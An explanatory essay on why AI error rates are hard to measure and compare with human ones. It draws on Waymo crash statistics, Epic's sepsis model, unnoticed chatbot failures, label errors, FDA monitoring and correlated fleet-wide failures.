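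Waymo also adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This has a large effect in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise their figure only to about 1.9, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from Waymo's focus on busy city streets. Waymo's adjustment makes sense for estimating what would happen if a person made the same trips, but the human baseline for one city can more than triple depending on which streets an analyst includes. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data don't record it.

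Despite these differences, the two analyses nearly agree on injury crashes overall, with reductions of 81% and 82%. This agreement is reassuring about the methods but isn't full confirmation, because both analyses rely on crash reports that Waymo writes and mileage that it chooses to publish. A modest error in the mileage wouldn't matter much. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, its crash rate in the IIHS study would rise from 1.28 to about 1.4.

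### What critics say about the figures

Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Streetsblog NYC (2026) objects that streets haven't become safer where Waymo operates. In San Francisco, deaths rose from 26 in 2023 to 27 in 2025, and injuries from 2,896 to 2,907. In Phoenix, pedestrian deaths rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023.

We can learn little about Waymo from these totals, because its cars do so little of the driving. In 2023 they drove 6.5 million miles without a driver in the Phoenix area, while people drove about 24 billion on the same kinds of road. Waymo's share was about 0.03% of the total, so even a fleet that never crashed would have had no visible effect on the city's deaths. It is fair to cite the figures against a claim that Waymo has already made a whole city safer.

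*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, another vehicle or a cyclist hit it some other way. These accounts come from Waymo, which has an interest in making its cars look good, but being hit from behind at a red light leaves little room for interpretation.

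When a Waymo did contribute to a crash, it had usually stopped somewhere it shouldn't have. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't cleared to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers in the truck complained of back pain.

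That crash would not count against Waymo in its comparison with human drivers, which excludes freeways and includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. Waymo gives a sound reason for the contact rule, which is that police data also leave out vehicles that nobody touches. But the rule is fair only if Waymos cause crashes without being touched about as often as human-driven cars do. A car that tends to stop in odd places may cause more of these crashes, and neither Waymo's figures nor the IIHS study can show whether it does.

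### Why deaths are harder to compare

People worry most about deaths, but deaths are too rare for the same kind of comparison. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do.

Suppose a fleet causes a death with probability p in each mile it drives. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is

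(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the fleet has had no deaths, a statistician can rule out, with 95% confidence, any death rate p that would make zero deaths less than 5% likely. The cut-off is where e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. The highest death rate compatible with the record is therefore about 3/n.

In 2013, the year Kalra and Paddock used, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The company would then have shown only that its cars are probably no worse than people. If the cars were 20% better, showing it would take about 5 billion miles, or 11 billion for an 80% chance that the test succeeds. A bigger improvement would take fewer miles to detect.

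Injuries are far more common than deaths, so by the same method, only 3.9 million injury-free miles are needed to show that driverless cars match the human injury rate. This is why Waymo can be confident about its injury rate but not its death rate.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's total was just short of 275 million miles. It had grown by about 100 million in six months, so it almost certainly passed 275 million in July. But that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in at least three fatal crashes.

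- In January 2025, a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of which was an empty Waymo. The website Humanoid Liability describes this as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car with nobody in it.
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona. According to the crash report filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the Waymo was slowing to turn and giving way to a pedestrian. A second car then hit the rider and, as Boing Boing (2025) recounts, drove off.
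- In August 2026, an SUV struck a pedestrian in Dallas and threw him into a Waymo, as reported by Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*.

Another driver or rider seems to have started each of these crashes. Leaving them out of only Waymo's record would still bias the comparison, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

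The first two crashes fall within the 271 million miles. The Dallas crash happened later, in a city that the total doesn't cover. Two deaths raise the bound from 3/n to about 6.3/n, so Waymo would need about 578 million miles to show that it matches the national rate. Two deaths in 271 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, which is lower than the national 1.09, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3.

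However, the national rate is a poor baseline for a city taxi because it includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. On ordinary streets in the areas they cover, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and it is known to have had two. If Waymo were no safer than human drivers, it would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. That is encouraging, but it just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and one more fatal crash that went unnoticed would raise the 6% to about 15%.

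Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a firm conclusion about deaths, which it includes in its figure for serious injuries. Its cars had 3 serious-injury crashes against an expected 58, and this is the best reason to think they also kill less often. Among human drivers, serious injuries and deaths tend to have the same causes, such as speeding and drinking. That might not be true of a system that handles ordinary danger well but occasionally fails very badly, and it will take more miles to find out whether Waymo's is one.

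A stricter baseline, such as sober drivers, would require still more driving. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, so sober drivers presumably have a lower death rate than average. Halving the death rate a fleet has to match doubles the miles needed to show a match.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, so they recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. Waymo's history supports their conclusion, since the company collected most of its miles while carrying paying passengers. This is a problem for anyone who wants proof of premise 2 before a machine takes over from people, because in driving, much of the proof came only after regulators had let the cars onto the road.

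### Other companies, other roads and later software

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published enough information about its mileage. Their data include 41 crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, that people might have reported to the police. Without the mileage, nobody can tell whether that record is good or bad. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after another vehicle threw a woman into the path of one of its cars, which then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

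Outsiders know even less about some current fleets. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts the descriptions in its crash reports. The Chinese service Apollo Go says it has driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but China's government doesn't publish crash data, and its censors remove posts about robotaxi problems. A city that licenses one of these companies because of Waymo's record is relying on evidence about a different company's driving system.

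Waymo's record may not carry over to new roads either. In the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, about a fifth of people's crashes happen on freeways. Waymo's cars now use some freeways, but the company says it has too few freeway miles to report a separate rate. None of its five areas gets much snow. Its results did stay similar as it expanded, and in its previous update, after adding Atlanta and airport trips, it again reported 82% fewer injury crashes. That is a reason for optimism about the next warm city, but much less so about a city with snowy winters, such as Minneapolis.

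The software also keeps changing, and Waymo's headline figures combine every version that has driven without a human. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 10 million miles before anyone noticed. It would cause about seven additional injury crashes, but the overall reduction would only fall from 82% to 81%. Waymo tests each release before putting it on the road, and catching a new fault depends more on those tests than on the 271 million miles already driven.

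## Why the error rate of an AI system in use is hard to know

Waymo's crashes are unusually easy to count, but an AI system's missed diagnosis or a chatbot's wrong answer often leaves no trace. A hospital that relies on premise 2, that the AI errs less than people, needs to know how often the AI errs on the hospital's own patients, and a developer's test may not measure that.

### The Epic sepsis model

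Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors often miss them. More than half of American hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which also offers a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

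Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model had an AUC, the ranking measure also used for bail tools, of 0.76–0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital and got 0.63. Liu and colleagues note that it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of the patients the model flagged went on to have sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

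Much of the gap came from how each side defined a correct prediction. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, pointed out that this trained the model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and ignored scores produced after a clinician had acted.

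A second Michigan study, of 77,000 adults, showed how much the timing of the scores matters. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those from before a blood culture was ordered. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that doctors already thought a patient might have sepsis, such as orders for cultures and antibiotics. If so, comparing the 87% with the doctors' performance would give the model credit for the doctors' work.

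Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 and outperformed the old one at every site. Its AUC was 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only predictions from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, so Epic seems to have largely fixed the old version's worst fault.

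### Patients unlike the test cases

The range from 0.82 to 0.92 is a problem for a buyer. The lowest score came from the University of Michigan, a specialist centre with complicated patients, and the highest from MetroHealth in Cleveland, which serves many people who could not otherwise afford care. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model finds sepsis more easily when patients arrive with it than when they develop it on the ward. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version's performance also varied between hospitals, and was worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

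The alert threshold needed to catch the same share of cases also differed between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set the threshold at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60%.

Liu and colleagues observe that developers usually build a model for a different population or setting from the one where it is used, so buyers often can't rely on the vendor's error figures. Human baselines often don't carry over between settings either. A doctor who is excellent at spotting sepsis in an emergency department may be much worse at it on a cancer ward.

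### Changes after the test

A test measures one version of a system at one time. All four health systems adjusted the second Epic model to data from their own past patients before using it, so Wong and colleagues can't say how well it works without that step. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first. A hospital therefore needs to check which version it has before relying on the encouraging 2026 results.

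Patients, data and clinical practice also change in ways that can make a model less reliable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls these changes "drift". A new laboratory machine or treatment guideline might be enough to cause it.

The AI can also distort the measurement by changing what its users do. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs had begun to fail. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which helps the patient qualify as a case and makes the alert look correct. The researchers doubt that this had much effect, because sepsis rates stayed at their earlier level and the old model had already been sending alerts. A useful alert can also be counted as a false alarm if it leads to treatment early enough to prevent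 organ failure, because the patient then never meets the definition.

### Failures that users don't report

A company that runs a chatbot can't easily check every answer, so it may rely on complaints. Potts and Sudhof estimated how much that approach misses in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026). They randomly sampled 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users had received free access in return for sharing their conversations. The sample excluded immediate refusals, sexual content and attempts to trick the model.

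No team could read 100,000 conversations closely, so Potts and Sudhof used newer AI models to identify the failures. Three models first tagged each turn with signals, such as a factual error by the AI or frustration from the user. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then used a short report of those tags, without seeing the conversation itself, to judge whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had shown any sign of noticing.

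It classed 62,557 of the conversations as failures. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In another 12%, the user complained, corrected the AI or repeated the request, and in the remaining 9% the user noticed some problems but missed others. A company that counted only the conversations in which a user reacted to a problem would have put the failure rate at about 13% instead of 63%.

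In these figures, "failure" covers much more than false statements. The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the user stops replying before reaching their goal, followed by plausible answers to the wrong question. The user wrote only one message in 63% of the conversations, so most conversations contained no user reaction to the answer. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. That is the better estimate of how often users who keep talking fail to object, and it is still high enough to make complaints a poor measure of error.

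The method of annotation adds some uncertainty. Potts and Sudhof compared Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 10,000 conversations. The two models agreed on the type of failure 94% of the time when they read the same report of tags, but only 86% of the time when they read the conversations directly. The tags were less reliable, since after correcting for chance, the researchers found only moderate agreement between the models about whether an answer contained a factual error. High agreement on the final classification shows that two models interpret a summary in the same way, but it is weaker evidence that the summary was right.

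The old models in WildChat also failed far more often than newer ones do. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message conversations and had four later models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the same requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, though Opus 4.6's own answers were among those it graded. Potts and Sudhof add that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the design almost guaranteed this, because no user ever saw the new answers. The experiment is good evidence that models have improved, but it provides little evidence about whether people have become better at noticing mistakes.

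Users objected most in software development, where they can run the code and see it break. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar illness can't test the answer that way. Complaints are therefore misleading even for comparing one use of AI with another, since a high complaint rate may only mean that the users are good at checking.

### Counting the decisions

Even a complete list of failures wouldn't give an error rate, because calculating a rate also requires the number of decisions. In August, ECRI (2026), an American non-profit organisation that works on patient safety, extended its network for reporting medical problems to cover errors by AI. Suppose it receives 30 reports about one system and 10 about another. The first may have three times the error rate, or hospitals may use it ten times as often. It is similarly hard to calculate error rates for most driverless-car companies, because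 their mileage data are missing.

It can also be unclear what counts as one decision. The Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the typical patient at Michigan received 93. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, counting each hospital stay once gave the model's second version an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of alerts were correct. Counting each score separately gave an AUC of 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. A manager choosing a system might want the first set of figures, but the second is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

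Nobody knows how many times a doctor considers and dismisses sepsis during a patient's stay, so AI and doctors can hardly be compared per decision. Comparing them per patient makes more sense, as long as all the patients are included. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out people who met the definition of sepsis within an hour, before a basic blood test was available. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so a setting that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total. Leaving those patients out is fair for measuring how well the model predicts when it has the data it needs, but a hospital deciding how many staff to assign to sepsis should include them.

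### When the reference answers are wrong

Testers mark an AI's decisions against reference answers, or labels, and these contain mistakes too. Suppose that an AI makes yes-or-no decisions and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The labels are wrong in a share *r*, and the two kinds of error are independent. The test records an error whenever the AI and the label disagree, which happens in two ways. The AI may be wrong and the label right, with probability e(1 − r), or the AI may be right and the label wrong, with probability r(1 − e). If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two possible answers, and the test marks the AI correct. So

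measured error = e(1 − r) + r(1 − e)

If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the labels are wrong 5% of the time, the measured error rate is 1.9% + 4.9% = 6.8%. That is more than three times the AI's true error rate, and nearly three-quarters of the apparent errors are mistakes in the labels.

A tester who knows *r* can work backwards, since

e = (measured error − r) / (1 − 2r)

With a measured error of 6.8% and *r* at 5%, this gives the true error of 2%. But a small mistake in *r* changes the answer a lot. A tester who believed that 4% of the labels were wrong would estimate the AI's error at 3.0%, and one who believed 6% would estimate it at 0.9%. The better the AI, the more the estimate depends on knowing the labels' error rate accurately.

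Independent label errors affect people's measured error rates in the same way, so they don't change the ranking. If doctors are truly wrong 6% of the time, the same test would measure their error rate as 10.4%. The AI would still have the lower measured rate, but its errors would seem about two-thirds as common as the doctors' when they are really a third as common.

However, labels rarely come from a source independent of people. In the extreme case, the doctor's own diagnosis serves as the label, and the doctor scores 100% by definition. A more realistic test would use labels from a colleague with similar training, who tends to make the same mistakes. Suppose that doctors and labels are each wrong in 5% of cases, and that both are wrong in 4%. The test counts an error only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the doctors' measured error rate is 1% + 1% = 2%. The AI is wrong in only 2%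 of cases, but its errors are independent of those in the labels, so its measured error rate is still 6.8%. The doctors appear to make less than a third as many mistakes as the AI when they actually make two and a half times as many.

The sepsis research has a version of this problem. A patient counted as a case only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so under the study's definition clinicians could recognise sepsis late but could never miss it. If the model had flagged a patient whose sepsis nobody treated, the study would have recorded a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves such patients out.

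This kind of label error can also make an AI look more accurate than it is. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses may learn their mistakes and then be marked correct for repeating them. AI judges can similarly inflate measured accuracy if they share the errors of the system they are marking. With selective labels, as in bail decisions, some of the reference answers don't exist.

### How regulators monitor medical AI

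The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, but *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) says that regulators have no central way to track how well the devices perform afterwards. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked hospitals, companies and the public to explain by 1 December 2025 how they measure performance after a device goes into use, what makes them investigate further, and how they respond when performance gets worse.

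Since then, the FDA has mostly been gathering advice and paying for research. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which covers monitoring after release, among other topics. The paper drew more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as offering competing views. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) reports on a contract to test whether groups of language models can grade AI-written radiology reports, using a million examinations. If this works, hospitals could check far more reports than radiologists have time to read. The method would need testing against errors that the model writing the reports and the models grading them are likely to share. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency also plans to prioritise guidance on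 AI in its 2027 fiscal year.

The most direct step is a contract with ECRI to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. Yesil writes that ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results on dashboards, but it will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so useful figures will not be available for some time. The hospitals that volunteer may also manage their AI more carefully than most, so the dashboards could overstate how well it performs in a typical hospital.

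Until then, many hospitals depend on a clinician to check the AI's output. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, doubts that this offers much protection by itself. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) gives his example of a clinician who must look at an X-ray after the AI has interpreted it. If the clinician only glances at it, the hospital still doesn't know how often its reviewers catch serious errors, so it also needs to audit the reviewers.

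### Are human errors any better measured?

Defenders of the human baseline can fairly reply that hospitals know even less about their doctors. Researchers had to review thousands of records by hand for the misdiagnosis studies that support premise 1, and hardly any hospital could state an individual doctor's error rate. An AI system can store every input and output along with the version that produced it. The Michigan researchers could evaluate the sepsis model on 77,000 patients because the hospital's computers had already saved the model's scores, calculated every 15 minutes. Nobody has a comparable record of each doctor's judgments. A developer can also run an old case through a new version of the software, while a doctor who sees an old case again may remember it.

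This is a strong reply to anyone who would reject AI only because its error rate is uncertain. But it doesn't establish premise 2, which is about the difference between two rates. If a hospital knows neither rate, it doesn't know which is lower. Logs can show how many decisions the system made and which version was in use, but they don't contain the right answers. If a log shows that the model gave a patient a score of 9, someone still has to find out whether the patient had sepsis.

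Outsiders often can't see an AI system's logs. Epic's model is proprietary, and Potts and Sudhof had to use conversations with old models because they knew of no comparable public data from the latest ones. Defenders who cite the logs as an advantage of AI should therefore want independent researchers to have access.

Errors in the data matter less when the gap between AI and people is large. Waymo's injury crash rate is so far below that of human drivers that even considerable errors would not close the gap. A lead of one or two percentage points in diagnosis could easily disappear, or grow, once someone corrected the labels.

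### Random audits and silent running

A hospital could estimate error rates by auditing decisions at random, whether or not anyone had complained about them. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and find 50 errors, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 6.5%. The reviewers shouldn't know whether a person or an AI made each decision, since they might judge one more harshly.

Serious errors are often rare, so a random audit can waste effort. Reviewers can instead start with the cases where the AI and the clinician disagree, which takes less work. Suppose both read the same 10,000 scans, answer yes or no, and disagree on 400. Reviewers examine all 400 and find that the AI was right on 250 and the clinician on 150. The AI therefore made 100 fewer errors, a difference of one percentage point. As in the Wisconsin bail trial, the cases of agreement (here the other 9,600 scans)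 can't change that difference.

Shared mistakes do affect the error rates. If reviewers also check a random 500 of the 9,600 scans on which the AI and the clinicians agreed, and find 2 shared mistakes, the whole group probably contains around 38. That would put the AI's error rate at about 1.9% and the clinicians' at 2.9%, although an estimate based on 2 mistakes is very rough. The estimate also requires highly accurate reviewers. If they were wrong on 5% of scans, they would wrongly report about 25 mistakes in the 500, far more than the 2 real ones. For this part of the audit, a hospital would need a more reliable check, such as a panel of specialists, a biopsy or the patient's later history, rather than another quick reading.

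For this to work, both parties have to judge the same cases, and neither should influence the other. A hospital can arrange that by running the AI silently on live cases and storing its answers without showing them to staff. The AI then can't prompt staff to place the orders that are later used to define a correct answer. Wong and colleagues had half of this design, because the four health systems kept the old Epic model running in the background after the new one took over the alerts. They say that running both models silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients.

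Silent running has to be repeated when the software or the patients change. It also measures the AI alone, and staff who can see its answers may perform differently. It also raises an ethical problem. In the hospital example, a silent AI would detect the finding in an average of 9.5 patients whose clinicians had missed it, and no one would be told. A hospital could avoid most of that harm by recording the clinician's reading first and having a second doctor review every disagreement the same day. Because the clinician's reading would already be recorded, helping the patient wouldn't affect the comparison.

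## One error repeated across many decisions

When all the hospitals in a health service use the same software, the pattern of the AI's misses can matter as well as their rate. A hospital can learn from a good audit that the AI misses half as many findings as its clinicians, but not whether the AI's future misses will be spread over years or happen all at once. Defenders of premise 3, that an AI error is no worse than a human one, usually think about one patient at a time, and a missed finding harms that patient equally whoever missed it.

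### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose that N decisions each go wrong with probability p. Let c be the correlation between any two of the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. The expected number of errors is Np, whatever c is. The variance, a measure of how far the number tends to stray from that average, is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)c]

The variance for independent errors is Np(1 − p). The square brackets add the effect of errors that occur together, which grows with N because each decision can go wrong along with N − 1 others. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation. For the hospital example, the formula gives:

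| Who reads the 100 scans | Correlation (c) | Average misses | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| AI | 0 | 5 | 2.2 |
| AI | 0.1 | 5 | 7.2 |
| AI | 1 | 5 | 21.8 |

With a correlation of 1, the AI misses the finding in either every patient or none. This could happen if the finding looked much the same in every patient and the software either recognised it or didn't. The hospitals would have a 95% chance of no misses and a 5% chance of 100 misses. Independent clinicians would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing more than 20.

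Even a correlation of 0.01 would make the AI's total vary as much as the clinicians'. Adding hospitals does little to reduce this variation. Across 10,000 hospitals, the independent clinicians' miss rate would typically stay within 0.3 percentage points of 10%, while the miss rate of an AI with a correlation of 0.1 would still vary by about 7 points around its 5% average.

Assuming that the clinicians' errors are independent favors the clinicians too much, since they learn from the same textbooks. If the correlation between their errors were 0.02, the standard deviation of their error count would rise from 3 to 5.2. A fair comparison therefore requires estimates of the correlation for both the clinicians and the AI.

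### When only the total counts

For a single patient who has one scan, the correlation makes no difference, and the patient should prefer the AI.

A health service can often reason the same way if it deals with many different findings and each miss does the same amount of harm. Suppose 20 rare findings turn up each year, each in 100 patients, and the AI either catches a given finding in all 100 or misses it in all 100. It will miss 100 patients a year on average, against 200 for the clinicians. In about one year in 13 it will fail on three or more findings and miss at least 300 patients, but over decades it will save many more people than it harms.

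The correlation matters when the harm grows faster than the number of errors. Suppose each missed patient soon needs an emergency bed, the region has 20 beds, and patients who can't get one die. The clinicians' 10 or so missed patients will nearly always fit. If the AI fails on everybody, 80 patients will have no bed. That has a 5% chance of happening, so the AI leads to an average of 4 deaths and the clinicians to almost none, even though the AI halves the average number of misses. Someone who accepts premise 5, that outcomes are what matter, should therefore still care about correlation.

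The harm from a shared error also depends on how soon someone notices it. If the first few missed patients return within days, the hospitals can withdraw the software before it reads the remaining scans. If the harm is irreversible and appears only years later, as it might with a slow-growing cancer, it could be too late to help any of the 100 patients by the time anyone notices. But a run of identical misses is likely to prompt an investigation, while ten misses at ten hospitals can look like bad luck. Where harm is reversible, shared errors may therefore be easier to deal with than scattered ones.

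### Waymo's fleet in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. (Waymo's whole fleet was only about twice that size, so the figure may count some cars more than once.) People had to retrieve stalled cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

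Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. When hundreds of lights failed together, the workers fell behind on these requests, and cars waited in the road. Testing the system one intersection at a time would have revealed little wrong with it. The cars' failures were correlated because they all depended on the same queue.

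Stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Human drivers were stuck in the gridlock too, and Waymo blames most of it on the outage, but a person at a dark intersection can pull aside for an ambulance without anyone's permission.

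None of these stoppages would count in a crash rate unless something hit a car. They also came when the city was least able to deal with them, just as the hospital in the earlier example was short of beds. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of taxis stopping during an earthquake, flood or fire. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car, one of the figures an outsider would need to estimate the risk.

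Wuhan had a case similar to San Francisco's. On 31 March 2026, a "system failure" stopped at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis there, some in the middle of the road, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Regulators then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

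### The school-bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator, traces the fault to one software release. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses, and the release changed how they predicted what other vehicles would do. A stopped car could now calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the road.

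All 3,067 cars with that software had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 police citations, and no car had hit anyone because of it. The company's safety board also considered a human baseline, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and still decided to recall the software.

Defenders of AI can fairly reply that one software update can fix a fault shared by a whole fleet. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. No authority could correct a bad habit in 3,000 human drivers in two weeks, or be sure afterwards that it had reached them all.

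This advantage depends on the update working. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether it did, because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), the investigation covers 2,895 cars, and schools have recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, although a car that passes a bus doesn't always get a citation.

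At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles, presumably with people at the wheel, passed the same bus. Human errors aren't always independent either, and one of these vehicles had been behind the Waymo and may have followed it.

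A later fault shows that errors by a shared system can cluster. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones, or missed signs for closed ramps, in at least 16 cases in the spring of 2026. By CBT News' count, one happened in Phoenix on 11 April, eight in Phoenix on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Sixteen unrelated mistakes would rarely fall on only three days in five weeks. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes, according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026). The restriction limited the danger, but it also prevented some freeway trips that the cars would have made safely.

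### A better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

The danger discussed so far is a rare disaster, which a defender might accept in exchange for better results on ordinary days. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that the ordinary results can get worse too. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers in a field rely on the same algorithm or on very similar ones. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

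A small invented case shows how this can go wrong. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, of whom two are good and one is bad. The recruiters and the algorithm place the bad candidate as follows:

| | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's recruiter | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Shared algorithm | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The algorithm is better because it is half as likely to put the bad candidate first. If both firms use it, the firm that hires first gets the bad candidate 10% of the time. The other firm has to take the algorithm's second choice, which is the bad candidate 40% of the time. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so its overall risk is 25%.

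If both firms instead use their own recruiters, whose rankings are independent, the firm that hires first gets the bad candidate 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, one good candidate and the bad one remain. The second firm's recruiter prefers the bad one 35% of the time: the 20% when the recruiter ranks the bad candidate first, plus half of the 30% when the bad candidate is second, because half the time the good candidate ranked above has already been hired. The second firm's risk is 80% × 35% = 28%, so the average risk across the two firms is 24%. The less accurate recruiters do slightly better because the second firm gets an independent ranking instead of taking the next candidate on the list the first firm used.

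The firms won't easily get back to 24%, though. Both would do better if neither used the algorithm, but each does better with it whatever the other does. If one firm returns to its recruiter while the other keeps the algorithm, the first firm's risk rises from 25% to 25.75%.

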